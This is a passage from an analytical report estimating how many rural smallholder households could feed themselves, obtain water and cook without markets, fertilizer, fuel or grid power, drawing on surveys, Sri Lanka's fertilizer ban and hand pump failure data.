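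The threshold depends heavily on maize yields. Average yields at these sites ranged from 200 to 1,100 kg per hectare. The family of four from the first worked example, which needed a harvest of about 1,000 kg, would have to plant 0.9 hectares at the highest of these yields and 5 hectares at the lowest. The best farmers at each site got between 1,100 and 2,650 kg per hectare, and at 2,650 kg the family would need less than 0.4 hectares. Giller and colleagues estimated that even if every farm in the Ethiopian, Tanzanian, Ghanaian and Malawian sites reached the highest yields that local agronomists thought possible without irrigation, only 42% to 53% of households would produce enough, because the rest have too little land.

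These percentages are probably too low. Even when Giller and colleagues included income and bought food, the median household in northern Ghana had only 695 kcal a day per adult man. Nobody lives on that for a year, so the survey must have missed a good deal of food, as the researchers themselves suspect. Another error pushes the percentages up. The researchers counted milk, eggs and meat as the amount of maize they would buy at local prices, but in a collapse a family might have no one to trade with.

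The six sites do not represent a continent. Of all 873 households, 26% had enough food, but the simple average of the six site percentages is 37% because the largest sample came from the site with the worst result. Waha and colleagues' range of 12% to 27% is lower, as expected, because it leaves out food that families sold.

Mulungu and colleagues again have a far more cheerful figure, with only 15% of households growing too few calories. Their own averages make this hard to believe. In Malawi, the average household had 0.71 hectares of crops that do not need pollinators, mainly cereals, and 0.62 hectares of crops that do, such as groundnuts and pigeon peas. Multiplying by the average calorie yields gives

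(0.71 × 2.55 million) + (0.62 × 1.82 million) ≈ 2.9 million kcal

against a yearly need, at their 2,100 kcal a day for 5.13 adult equivalents, of about 3.9 million. Multiplying averages is crude, but a country where the average household falls a quarter short is unlikely to be one where 85% of households have enough.

### Net food buyers and people without land

Another way to find households that grow enough food is to look for those that sell more staple food than they buy, since they must have grown at least as much as they ate. Economists count these net sellers to learn who suffers when food prices rise. The World Bank working paper *Are Low Food Prices Pro-Poor?* (Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik, 2008) counted them in nine low-income countries: Bangladesh, Cambodia, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Madagascar, Zambia, Bolivia, Nicaragua and Peru. On average, 32% of rural households were net sellers. Vietnam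 had the highest share, at 48%, while Bangladesh had 23% and Peru 15%.

The other 68% are net food buyers. About half of the rural buyers live mainly from wages or a business and are not farmers. That leaves about 34% of rural households as farmers who buy more food than they sell, compared with the 32% who sell more than they buy. On these figures, nearly half of farming households (32 out of 66) would grow at least the staples they eat. This estimate is rough because it averages nine very different countries and because people who eat too little can still be net sellers.

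Many net buyers also spend only slightly more on food than they earn from selling it. Almost half of all net buyers in the nine countries, urban and rural, were what the paper calls marginal, meaning that a rise in food prices would hardly affect them. Some may not be short of food at all. A farmer who sells 200 kg of maize at harvest for 20 cents a kilogram and buys back 150 kg in the lean season for 40 cents a kilogram earns $40 and spends $60. That farmer counts as a net buyer despite growing 50 kg more than the family ate.

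Families also switch between being net sellers and net buyers of food from year to year. Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik cite a survey that followed the same Vietnamese households from 1993 to 1998. In that time, 29% of the net sellers became net buyers, and 21% of rural net buyers became net sellers. So a household that could feed itself when it was surveyed might not be able to during a collapse.

These studies suggest that between a quarter and a half of small-farm households grow enough calories to feed themselves in an ordinary year. The lower end fits the crowded African highlands and the upper end fits countries like Vietnam and Cambodia. The share would shrink without fertilizer.

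The people furthest from self-sufficiency are often the poorest. Net buyers had higher average incomes than net sellers in almost all of the nine countries, because net buyers include townspeople and rural families with salaries. But among poor households, net sellers were better off in five countries and worse off in only one. In Ethiopia, Sibhatu and Qaim also found that severely undernourished households got a smaller share of their calories from their own fields than well-fed households did. They suspect that the undernourished households have the least land, though the survey has no data on farm size.

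In South Asia, many of the rural poor have no land. *Affordability of nutritious diets in rural India* (Raghunathan, Headey and Herforth, 2021) describes the poorest Indian households as net consumers of food because they are so often landless or have tiny farms. Millions of them live mainly by selling their labor. In national survey data from 2011–12, more than 70% of households relied entirely on the market even for rice and wheat.

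In a collapse, landless laborers would depend on payment in grain, which has precedents. Dzanku and colleagues describe research from Mali, Gambia and Burkina Faso in the 1970s and 1980s, when villagers whose stores had run out worked in exchange for grain from neighbors who still had some. Others sold animals to buy grain, as herders routinely do. These arrangements need no trucks or electricity, but in a place like the Usambara Mountains, where only 18% of farms produce enough for themselves, few neighbors would have grain to spare.

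### What COVID-19 tested

Research in five African countries found that when governments restricted travel and closed markets in 2020, the effects on incomes and consumption were similar in towns and in the countryside. Dzanku and colleagues cite this research. They wrote partly to dispute the assumption, common in African policy debates, that villagers could wait out the crisis on homegrown food.

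Other findings are mixed. Tabe-Ojong, Gebrekidan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 in rural Africa*, telephoned households in Kenya, Namibia and Tanzania between April and July 2020. Many had trouble getting food, and restrictions were associated with food insecurity. *Impact of COVID-19 on Food Security in Ethiopia* reports World Bank surveys in which a quarter of farming households lost income early in the pandemic, and 60% of rural households could not cope with the loss at all. Some farmers worked their land less because they could not travel or hire help. The review *The COVID-19 pandemic and food security in low- and middle-income countries* reports that food insecurity rose much more in Mali's towns than in its villages, but that researchers in Nigeria found no difference. The lack of a difference in Nigeria is to be expected, since rural households there buy nearly three-quarters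 of their food.

The best evidence that rural households can be insulated from market disruptions comes from phone surveys of households and food sellers in rural Liberia and Malawi. *COVID-19 market disruptions and food security* reports that market activity fell sharply but food insecurity did not increase, though the researchers had expected it to rise a lot. Their explanation is that these villages had so little connection to the cities, and earned so little from trade, that they had little to lose.

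That result is some evidence, but the pandemic was a mild test. Trucks kept running and ports stayed open, so most villagers could still buy salt, oil and grain, though less often and at higher prices. The restrictions also came and went within months. If a village did well in 2020, we know it can get through a season of reduced trade, but we don't know whether it could get through a year without any.

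### One household's year without markets

A hypothetical family shows how the timing works. Like the family in the first example, it has four members and needs 780 kg of grain a year, or 65 kg a month. Its food follows the Ethiopian averages. The November harvest leaves 610 kg after seed and losses, which is 78% of the year's need. In a normal year, the family eats 450 kg and sells 160 kg soon after the harvest, when it needs cash. It buys the remaining 330 kg it needs with that money and wages from day labor. In this example, all markets close on January 1.

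| Month | Own grain eaten (kg) | Grain left (kg) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | 42 | 488 | The family sells 80 kg and buys 23 kg of other food |
| December | 42 | 366 | It sells another 80 kg and again buys 23 kg |
| January | 65 | 301 | Markets close, and the money from the sales buys nothing |
| February | 65 | 236 | Salt and oil run low |
| March | 65 | 171 | There is no paid work to be had |
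| April | 65 | 106 | The lean season begins |
| May | 65 | 41 | The family starts eating its hens |
| June | 41 | 0 | The grain runs out around June 19 |
| July | 0 | 0 | The main rains start, and the fields need work |
| August | 0 | 0 | Weeding continues on an empty stomach |
| September | 0 | 0 | Neighbors with early fields begin to harvest |
| October | 0 | 0 | The family's own crop is nearly ripe |

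The family is without grain for more than four months, including the months when it has to tend the next crop. Wild food would help a little. In Burkina Faso, the women studied by Lourme-Ruiz and colleagues ate wild grapes in May and shea plums in June and July, when stores were low. But fruit has far fewer calories than grain, and everybody else in the village would be picking it too.

If the family started rationing on January 1, its 366 kg store would last until the end of October at 37 kg a month. That is 56% of its need, or about 1,050 kcal a day per person. Sibhatu and Qaim class anything under 1,500 kcal as severe undernourishment. The family would also have to guess in January that the markets would still be shut in October, even though most people would expect them to reopen before then.

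If the markets had closed on November 1, before the family sold anything, it could have eaten 51 kg a month all year, or about 1,470 kcal per person a day. About 12% of rural Ethiopian households reported eating less than 1,500 kcal in 2010–11, so people do live at that level, at least for a time, though some of these households surely underreported what they ate. Closure in June would also be less dangerous than closure in January, because the family would have stretched its own food with bought food for five more months. It would have about 180 kg left, enough to last until late August. The worst time for the markets to close is just after the harvest sales, when the family has sold a fifth of its year's food.

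## Fertilizer, seed, fuel and machines on small farms

Small-farm households that grow enough to feed themselves use whatever fertilizer, seed, fuel and machinery they can afford. Some small farms use a lot of these inputs. Farmers in Vietnam, most of whom have tiny fields, use over three times as much fertilizer per hectare as farmers in the United States, while farmers in Uganda use almost none.

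### Inputs by region

*Fertilizer use* ranks countries by the total nitrogen, phosphate and potash their farmers applied per unit of arable land in 2023, based on FAO statistics.

| Region | Kilograms of nutrients per hectare of arable land |
|---|---|
| China | 394 |
| South-East Asia | Vietnam 420, Indonesia 311, Cambodia 51, Myanmar 25 |
| South Asia | Bangladesh 392, India 199, Nepal 68 |
| Andes | Ecuador 217, Peru 94, Bolivia 9 |
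| Sub-Saharan Africa | Malawi 87, Ethiopia 45, Nigeria 4, Uganda 3 |

These averages cover farms of every size. They count fertilizer spread on orchards and plantations but divide the total by arable land, which excludes them. Oil palms therefore inflate Malaysia's figure to 2,926 kg, and coffee probably inflates Vietnam's. Land that bears two crops a year is counted only once, so a Vietnamese rice crop gets less fertilizer than the average in the table. China's average is a fair guide to smallholders because nearly all Chinese farms are small, but Peru's is a poor one because it combines irrigated export farms on the coast with potato fields in the highlands.

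The best baseline for Africa is still Sheahan and Barrett's analysis of World Bank surveys from 2010 to 2012, which covered more than 22,000 farming households in Ethiopia, Malawi, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. Christiaensen (2017) summarizes their results in *Agriculture in Africa*. A third of the households used synthetic fertilizer. Average use was 26 kg of nutrients per hectare, including households that used none, so users applied perhaps 80 kg. More than 40% of households used fertilizer in Malawi, Ethiopia and Nigeria, 17% in Niger and Tanzania, and hardly any in Uganda. Between 24% and 41% of maize growers bought seed. Fewer than 1% of households owned a tractor, and fewer than 5% had any irrigation.

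If more than 40% of Nigerian households used fertilizer around 2011, a national average of 4 kg in 2023 means either that use has fallen sharply or that one of the sources is wrong. The household surveys are probably more reliable, because interviewers asked about each field.

In India, industrial inputs reached most fields a generation ago. According to the official survey report *Cultivation Practices in India*, in 1998 farmers used fertilizer on 81% of the area under field crops, irrigation on 66%, improved or hybrid seed on 59%, and tractors or power tillers (two-wheeled machines the farmer walks behind) on 54%. The tractor share must be higher by now. Few smallholders in India or China need to own a tractor, since they can hire someone who has one, so ownership figures understate how much they rely on diesel. On steep fields in the Andes, many farmers still work with oxen or a foot plow.

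### When the nitrogen runs down

Nitrogen is the nutrient that usually limits a grain harvest. Synthetic fertilizer supplies 56% of the nitrogen that reaches the world's cropland and 38% in Africa, according to FAO's *Cropland nutrient balance*. The rest comes mainly from manure, from bacteria that live on the roots of legumes, and from the air. FAO also reports how much nitrogen is left over after the harvest, and what share the harvest removes. Those two numbers are enough for a rough yearly budget:

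| Nitrogen per hectare of cropland, 2023 | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Added from all sources | 173 kg | 41 kg |
| Removed in the harvest | 78 kg | 28 kg |
| Left over | 95 kg | 13 kg |
| Added if synthetic fertilizer stops | about 60 kg | about 25 kg |

Asian crops take up only 45% of the nitrogen they get, because farmers apply so much, while African crops take up 68%. If Asian crops became as efficient as African ones once nitrogen was scarce, they would take up about 41 of the remaining 60 kg. That is a little over half of what they take up now, so Asian harvests would fall by nearly half. African harvests would fall by up to 38%, with large losses on many farms in Malawi and little loss on most farms in Uganda. This budget makes the crude assumption that calories are proportional to nitrogen, and also assumes that the supply of manure does not fall.

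Yields would take time to drop that far. Soil stores nitrogen in decaying plant matter and releases some of it every season, so the first crop without fertilizer would draw partly on that reserve. In the 1960s, crops in Oceania removed 59% more nitrogen than they received, and the extra could only have come from such a reserve. By the third season, a sandy field would have little nitrogen left to release, while a heavy soil rich in plant matter might keep releasing it for longer.

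Phosphorus should last longer in Asia, where fields gain about 10 kg per hectare a year and the soil retains much of it. African fields already lose about 1 kg of phosphorus and 8 kg of potassium per hectare a year. Farmers there once restored the soil by leaving land unplanted for several years, but only 1.2% of farmland was fallow in the six countries that Sheahan and Barrett studied. African crops yield about a fifth of what they could, and Giller and colleagues blame much of this shortfall on continuous cropping without replacing nutrients.

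Some African farmers would lose less without fertilizer than their use of it suggests. Christiaensen reports that on almost half of the plots in one of Nigeria's main maize-growing systems, the extra maize from fertilizer was worth less than the fertilizer cost. High transport costs explain much of this, as does the crop's weak response to fertilizer.

### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

On May 6, 2021, the government of Sri Lanka abruptly banned imports of chemical fertilizer. It said it wanted to protect health and the environment, and it was also running out of foreign currency. Sri Lanka imported most of its chemical fertilizer and had almost no market in organic fertilizer, so the ban was close to a nationwide experiment in cutting off fertilizer to small rice farms.

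*Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) combines customs records with two decades of satellite images of rice fields. Fertilizer imports fell by more than 99% within four months. Farmers planted as much land as before, but rice yields per hectare fell by about 32% in Maha, the main growing season.

Other estimates range widely. *Research reveals that paddy yield per acre declined by 53%* (Sri Lanka Ministry of Agriculture, 2023) reports a survey by a state research institute, but interviewers asked farmers about the season months after it had ended. Global Press Journal reports that the rice harvest in the northern district of Vavuniya fell by 52%, from 101,831 to 49,218 tons. Niwarthana, Dissanayake and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector*, also found that production dropped, but they found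 no significant effect on yield or income when they compared matched farms, which they attributed to the ban ending quickly. That null result is not very persuasive, because a nationwide ban leaves few unaffected farms for comparison. The 32% estimate is the most careful, but it is not independent of official statistics, because the researchers behind it calibrated their satellite method on government yield data.

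It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the loss of fertilizer. The government lifted most of the restrictions by July 2021 and the rest in November, and some farmers bought poor-quality fertilizer on the black market, so a complete cutoff would have done more damage. But the ban also covered pesticides and weedkillers, as S&P Global reports, and the state had previously given rice farmers free fertilizer. Fuel and labor also became more expensive. In an economic model by Ghose and colleagues, halving fertilizer use lowered yields by only 1.3% (groundnuts) to 14.3% (potatoes), depending on the crop. Either the model understates how much rice depends on fertilizer or other shortages caused part of the 32% fall. The distinction matters less for an infrastructure collapse, because pesticides and fuel would disappear at the same time.

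Losses varied widely among farmers. One 63-year-old in the north told Global Press Journal that his yield had dropped by more than 60%, and he switched to groundnuts because they need no chemical fertilizer. The Business Post's *Fertiliser ban decimates Sri Lankan crops as government popularity ebbs* describes a farmer whose earnings fell from 85,000 to 15,000 rupees, which left him with 200 rupees after he paid for the harvesting. Others stopped farming for sale and grew food for their families, according to Sunday Observer's *The fertiliser ban that went awry*.

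The government made up part of the shortfall by importing rice from Myanmar and India. It also allowed fertilizer back in after one bad season, so Sri Lanka provides no evidence about a third season without it.

### Price shocks from 2022 to 2026

Fertilizer became scarcer and more expensive worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Global use fell for two years, then rose 6% in 2024 to 200 million tonnes of nutrients, close to the 2020 record, according to Rural Voice's *Global Fertilizer Use Rebounds but Prices Remain Volatile, FAO Warns*.

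A larger disruption began at the end of February 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to the food policy institute IFPRI, the Middle East supplies about a third of the world's exports of urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer. World urea prices roughly doubled by April, according to the Food Security Portal. *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reported in October that Gulf shipments were still largely halted. But nitrogen prices had fallen back toward their pre-war level by September, while phosphate stayed scarce and expensive, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026).

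Most smallholders could still get some fertilizer throughout. India raised its subsidies to shield farmers from the world price (IFDC, 2026), and China announced that it would let urea exports resume. These responses depended on working factories elsewhere and on governments that could pay. A collapse would leave neither, so the fertilizer market's recovery in 2026 is weak evidence that small farms could cope without fertilizer.

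### Who saves seed and who buys it

Poor farmers plant less saved seed than many people assume. In *Seed systems smallholder farmers use*, McGuire and Sperling (2015) studied 2,592 households in Malawi, Kenya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, Zimbabwe and Haiti. By weight, 51% of the seed came from local markets, 31% from the farmers' own stores, 9% from friends, neighbors and relatives, and 2.4% from dealers in commercial seed. Haiti and South Sudan account for over three-quarters of the weight, so the totals mostly describe those two countries. Dealers supplied 17.5% of the seed in Malawi and 11.6% in Kenya.

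Where farmers get their seed depends heavily on the crop. Farmers saved 79% of their sweet potato cuttings and 51% of their sorghum seed, but only 30% of their maize seed and 10% of their bean seed. Small, dry grains such as sorghum and millet store well, while beans are harder to keep. Poorer farmers also save less. In the Congolese sample, farmers with under half a hectare saved 18% of their seed and bought 54% at local markets, while those with over 2 hectares saved 77%. A family that runs out of food in the lean season eats its seed, then has to buy more.

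Seed from a local market is usually grain that a nearby farmer grew and a trader set aside as fit for planting, so it depends on trade but not on a factory. More than half of all the seed in the study was bought with cash. Zimbabwe gives some idea of what happens when money loses its value. Farmers surveyed there in 2009, just after hyperinflation, got only 10% of their seed from local markets, but 45% from their own stores and 22% from people they knew. They managed to plant, but another 16% of their seed came from government and aid agencies, and nobody would supply that in a collapse.

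Hybrid seed is the exception, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less than the original. Breeders make a hybrid by crossing inbred lines, and its extra vigor partly disappears in the next generation. A standard formula estimates the yield from saved seed:

yield from saved seed = hybrid yield − (hybrid yield − average yield of the parent lines) ÷ number of parent lines

Suppose a maize hybrid yields 3 tonnes per hectare and its two parent lines yield 1 tonne each. Seed saved from the hybrid would yield 3 − (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2 tonnes, a third less. With three parent lines, the loss would be about 22%. In theory, yields should then stay about the same in later seasons if the farmer saves seed from many plants and the soil doesn't decline. Wheat and most rice pollinate themselves, so ordinary improved varieties change little when farmers replant them. China is more exposed because it grows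 a lot of hybrid rice.

### Oxen, tractors and pumps

A farmer who loses the use of a tractor can realistically dig half a hectare by hand, but it takes a few weeks of hard work. If the rains have already started, each week of delay reduces the harvest. Oxen are faster, but families who switched to hired tractors have often sold theirs.

Draft animals are slow to replace. A cow carries a calf for nine months, only about half of calves are male, and a young ox needs roughly three years before it can pull a plow all day. A calf conceived on the day the grid failed would be ready in the fourth year. Until then, a district would have to share the animals it had, and some hungry owners would eat theirs. Farmers can also train cows to plow, but the cows then produce less milk and fewer calves. Farmers might still plow some fields with leftover fuel in the first season, but by the third, the number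 of working animals would limit how much land they could plow.

Grid-powered pumps would stop on the first day, and diesel pumps would stop when the fuel ran out. Solar pumps would run until a part broke. Gravity-fed canals and reservoirs would keep supplying water as long as people maintained them.

People can't easily replace a pump with their own muscles. A dry-season wheat crop on half a hectare may need 400 mm of irrigation, or 2,000 tonnes of water. Lifting that from a well 10 meters deep takes

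2,000,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 10 m ≈ 196 million joules ≈ 54 kilowatt-hours

A person working steadily at 75 watts for five hours a day delivers less than 0.4 kilowatt-hours, so the pumping would take about 145 days with a perfect pump and far longer with a real one. A pair of oxen could do it in about a month. Most families without oxen would give up the dry-season crop and live on what they could grow with rain. The full loss would come in the first dry season. It would be small in much of sub-Saharan Africa, where few households irrigate.

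### Manure, legumes and more work

Advocates of organic farming reply that farmers fed themselves for thousands of years without factory nitrogen, and that Sri Lanka failed because it moved too fast. Ghose and colleagues report that Thilak Kariyawasam, president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement, argued that soil needs two or three seasons to build up the microbes that improve it. This may well be true, but farmers would get no more warning of a collapse than they did of the ban.

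The amount of manure is a harder problem. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* estimated how much organic fertilizer Sri Lanka had or could produce, and found that no scenario supplied enough nitrogen for the country's rice and plantation crops. In India, farmers already spread manure on 74% of the field-crop area in 1998, so much of the supply was in use alongside the synthetic fertilizer it would have to replace.

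In the Asian budget above, synthetic fertilizer provides about 112 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Dry cattle manure is roughly 1% nitrogen, so replacing the fertilizer on half a hectare would take 5.6 tonnes of manure, or about 220 trips with a 25 kg basket. One animal produces perhaps a tonne of dry manure a year, so six cattle would be enough. But they would eat about 13 tonnes of dry fodder, and half a hectare of grain yields only 2 or 3 tonnes of straw. The other 10 tonnes would have to come from grazing land. Manure could therefore keep fields fertile for families with access to pasture, but not for most families in densely farmed plains. Even half that amount of manure would help, because Asian fields lose so much of the nitrogen they now receive.

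Legumes need no manure for nitrogen, but they take up land. In the four-country African data in the previous section, cereals and similar crops yielded 2.55 million kcal per hectare, compared with 1.82 million for a group that includes groundnuts and pigeon peas. A family that plants half its land in the second group loses about 14% of its calories at first. To break even, it would need 29% higher cereal yields on the other half. A cereal crop that follows legumes could gain that much where the soil is exhausted, but probably not where it is still fertile.

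Weeding more often and planting on time can also raise yields. But this work falls in the same weeks as digging, carrying manure and lifting water, and a family short of food would have less strength for all of it.

### Half a hectare without inputs

A large loss does not always leave a family hungry. Christiaensen gives average cereal yields for 2012 to 2014, which can be applied to the family of four from the earlier examples. In the table, the family grows one grain crop a year on half a hectare, and the grain has the same food value as maize. As in the first example, it loses 15% of the harvest in storage and sets aside 50 kg for seed and chicken feed. The 50 kg stays the same when the harvest shrinks, so the ratio is not simply proportional to the yield. For the South Asian family today, the calculation is

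(1,550 kg × 0.85 − 50 kg) ÷ 782 kg ≈ 1.6

Without inputs, the assumed loss of yield is half in Asia, in line with the nitrogen budget, and a quarter in Africa.

| Where the family lives | Yield with today's inputs (tonnes per hectare) | Self-sufficiency ratio today | Ratio without inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| South Asia | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

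The Chinese family is still the best fed even though it loses the most grain. The African family loses the least, but it was already short of food. Independence from industrial inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether a family would have enough to eat, unless its farm also has enough land. The table leaves out the loss of pumped water, which would hurt the Asian families more. It also overstates how much food rice growers would have, because removing the husk and bran reduces rice's weight by about a third. If the Chinese family grew only rice, its ratio would be barely above 1.

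The South Asian family breaks even if its harvest falls by 37%. By the same calculation, the 32% loss that Ghose and colleagues measured in Sri Lanka would cut its harvest to 1,054 kg and its ratio to 1.08. The 53% loss in the ministry's survey would cut the harvest to 729 kg and the ratio to 0.73, which is enough food for less than nine months.

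## Water, cooking fuel and grain milling without the grid

A family that can still feed itself from half a hectare also needs drinking water and a way to make dry grain digestible. Most people who can manage both without the grid have electricity, so counting only people without electricity misses them.

### Electricity and cooking fuel

In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). More than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, including 447 million in rural areas. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a higher world total, about 730 million, in *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark*, a commentary by Diarra, Roge and colleagues. The IEA's sources include national statistics, utility records and sales of off-grid equipment.

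About 2 billion people cook with wood, charcoal, coal, kerosene or other polluting fuels. Even if that includes everyone without electricity, at least 1.3 billion people with electricity still cook this way. Without power, they would lose lighting, phone charging and perhaps a fan, but they could still cook.

Most of these cooks live in the countryside. The World Bank reports that 56% of rural people have clean cooking, which leaves about 1.5 billion of the 3.5 billion rural people without it. In an infrastructure collapse, some of them would have to change fuel, because kerosene would run out and coal would reach only people near mines. Charcoal supplies would be more secure because villagers can make it themselves.

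The number of people without clean cooking has halved since 2010, mostly because of progress in Asia, according to the IEA's *Clean Cooking in Africa 2026* (2026). In sub-Saharan Africa the number is still rising, and the IEA now puts it above 1 billion, as Mongabay's *Clean cooking expands at record pace in Africa* (2026) reports. Clean cooking saves many lives, since smoky kitchens contribute to some 3 million deaths a year. It also tends to replace gathered fuel with fuel delivered by truck. In the IEA's *A roadmap for universal energy access*, more than 60% of the households that gain clean cooking do so with bottled gas.

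A family that runs out of gas can cook over a fire between three stones if it has fuel. At roughly 1 kg of dry wood per person a day, a family of four burns about 1.5 tonnes a year. A half-hectare farm without trees could just about supply enough fuel from its 2 or 3 tonnes of straw, if the oxen didn't need it. Dung burns well too, but burning it loses nitrogen that the fields would need once synthetic fertilizer was gone.

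### Where rural people get their water

The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025) gives the latest global figures on drinking water by households' main source.

| Main source for rural people, 2024 | World | Sub-Saharan Africa | Central and Southern Asia | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piped water | 49% | 23% | 43% | 59% |
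| Boreholes, protected wells and springs, rainwater, bottled or delivered water | 41% | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Unprotected wells and springs | 7% | 21% | 2% | 6% |
| Rivers, lakes, ponds and canals | 3% | 9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Protected wells have a lining and a cover that keep dirty water out. People can draw water from both protected and unprotected wells with a bucket and rope, so the distinction hardly matters in a power cut. The second row covers 1.4 billion rural people and combines sources that would keep working after a collapse, such as hand pumps and rain barrels, with sources that would stop at once. These include boreholes with electric pumps and water delivered by tanker truck, which was the main source for 56% of rural people in Turkmenistan in 2019.

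The row for piped water has a similar problem, because the regional figures do not separate systems fed by gravity from those that need electric pumps. Many mountain villages pipe water downhill from a spring, and their taps would keep running for as long as the pipes held. Elsewhere an electric pump fills a tank on a tower, and the taps run dry a day or so after the power fails.

A rough estimate of how many rural people drink without grid power can start with the sources that certainly need none. About 95 million rural people use surface water and 240 million use unprotected wells and springs. Almost 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, presumably most of them rural, get their drinking water mainly from hand pumps, according to Ask for Water's *Stop the Rot III* (2022). An older estimate for India, which Foster, Furey and colleagues (2019), in *Functionality of handpump water supplies*,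 cite, is more than 400 million. Together that makes

95 + 240 + 200 + 400 ≈ 935 million people

The Indian figure dates from 2011, and many of those families have since got taps. If half of them now have taps, the total falls to about 735 million. The total would be nearly 1.8 billion if nobody in the table's second row needed power. A reasonable guess is that two-thirds of the people in that row could manage without it, which gives a total of about 1.3 billion, somewhat more than a third of the rural population. Villages with gravity-fed taps would add to this.

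The surveys also record only the main source. A household that drinks from a tap may have an old well in the yard or a stream ten minutes away, so losing the tap would seldom leave it without water, though the water would often be dirtier. Boiling 10 liters a day over an open fire would add roughly 1.4 kg to the wood a family burns each day for cooking, an increase of a third. Many families wouldn't boil their water, and some people would die of diarrhea or cholera. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, though, most people already run this risk, because only 24% have an improved source free of contamination.

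### How a hand pump works and fails

Drinking water takes much less energy than irrigation. Three hundred people who use 10 liters each a day for drinking and cooking need 3,000 liters. Lifting that by 20 meters takes

3,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 20 m ≈ 0.59 million joules ≈ 0.16 kilowatt-hours

One person working at 75 watts could deliver that in a little over two hours, or perhaps four with a real pump, so human power can replace the grid for drinking water. The dry-season wheat crop would take 145 days.

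In a common hand pump, a handle moves a piston in a cylinder below the water level. Metal rods connect the two, running down inside a pipe called the rising main. When the user pushes the handle down, the piston rises, the valve in it shuts, and the water above it is lifted. Suction opens a second valve at the bottom of the cylinder and draws in new water. When the handle comes up, the bottom valve shuts, the piston valve opens, and the piston sinks through the water. A rubber or plastic seal around the piston keeps water from leaking back past it.

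Every stroke rubs the seal against the cylinder, so the seal is usually among the first parts to wear out. Rods break or come unscrewed, and pipes leak. MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa*, took apart the pumps on 145 boreholes in Ethiopia, Uganda and Malawi. They found corrosion on 53% of the galvanized steel pipes. Manufacturers chose plastic because it doesn't rust, but 82% of the plastic pipes were damaged. The researchers deliberately included many poorly working pumps, so the average African pump is probably in better shape.

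Foster, Furey and colleagues estimate that 26% of hand pumps in sub-Saharan Africa (175,000 of 680,000) were out of order in 2015. The share was 11% in Burkina Faso, 19% in Uganda, 42% in Nigeria and 58% in Burundi. Official figures are much lower in India (6%) and Bangladesh (9%), which have most of the pumps in their data. The Indian figure is probably too low, since the ministry that reported it gave 11.8% in 2009. If Indian pumps do break less often or get repaired sooner, one likely reason is that India makes its own pumps and parts.

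Repair times are harder to pin down. Suppose a typical African pump breaks down twice a year. For 26% of pumps to be out of order at any time, the average repair would have to take

0.26 × 365 days ÷ 2 ≈ 47 days

If pumps broke down once a year, the wait for a repair would be about three months. Both estimates are too long, because villagers gave up on some of the broken pumps years ago. Still, waits of several weeks are common enough that MacAllister and colleagues needed a category for pumps out of action for more than 30 days in a year.

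For a collapse, the reasons pumps stay broken matter more than the reasons they fail. *Connecting narratives and numbers* (MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same 145 boreholes, found that physical conditions, such as worn parts and low water, largely determined whether a pump failed during the year. How long it stayed broken that year depended mainly on demand, money and access to spare parts. RWSN's *The presence of a handpump* (2024) reports that the Mvila division of Cameroon already has no shop that sells spare parts and too few people who can do repairs.

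### Years without spare parts

Hand pumps can last a long time if spare parts are available. A project on the south coast of Kenya installed more than 550 of them between 1983 and the mid-1990s. Foster, Willetts and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors associated with rural water supply failure*, visited 571 pump sites there in 2013, most from that project, and found 55% still working. If the typical pump was 24 years old, the net loss was about 2.5% a year. The true loss was higher, because the researchers never found 109 of the recorded water points, and many of those had probably stopped working years earlier. Pumps were more likely to fail where the water was salty or deep, or where the spare-parts dealer was farther away.

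Without any spare parts, pumps would be lost much faster, but nobody can say how fast. Villagers could cut a new seal from leather or an inner tube, and take rods and pipes from a neighboring pump that was beyond repair. Suppose 15% of working pumps failed for good each year in a region where people were good at such repairs, and 30% where they were not. The table applies both rates to the 200 million Africans who now rely on hand pumps.

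| Years without parts | People still served if 15% of pumps fail each year | If 30% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 140 million |
| 2 | 145 million | 98 million |
| 3 | 123 million | 69 million |
| 5 | 89 million | 34 million |
| 10 | 39 million | 6 million |

These figures are based on each pump keeping its present users, but people whose pump failed would walk to the next one. That pump would serve more people for a while but wear out sooner. The common models are designed for up to 300 users.

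Villagers can also still draw water from a borehole after its pump fails. The hole is too narrow for a bucket, but once they have pulled out the pump, they can lower a bailer, a length of pipe with a valve at the bottom. A bailer 8 cm wide and a meter long holds about 5 liters. If each haul took a minute, 3,000 liters would take ten hours, so a village of 300 could get just enough water for drinking and cooking by working in shifts all day. This is practical where the water is 17 meters down, the median in the Kenyan records, but it would be miserable at 60 meters, the deepest there. Bailers would also work in many boreholes that now have electric pumps, including those that herders use, though watering cattle takes far more hauling.

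If the pumps failed, villagers would therefore have more work and worse health for years before many villages ran out of water. In dry regions with deep groundwater and no rivers, however, people might have to leave within days of losing a motor pump.

### Solar pumps

The British Geological Survey's *New research could help provide a more reliable water supply* (2026) notes that rural water systems in Africa are moving toward solar power and pipes. In a typical system, solar panels power an electronic controller that runs a motor pump inside the borehole. The pump fills a raised tank while the sun shines, and water flows from the tank to the taps by gravity. Because the tank stores water for later use, the system doesn't need a battery, which would be one of the first parts to wear out.

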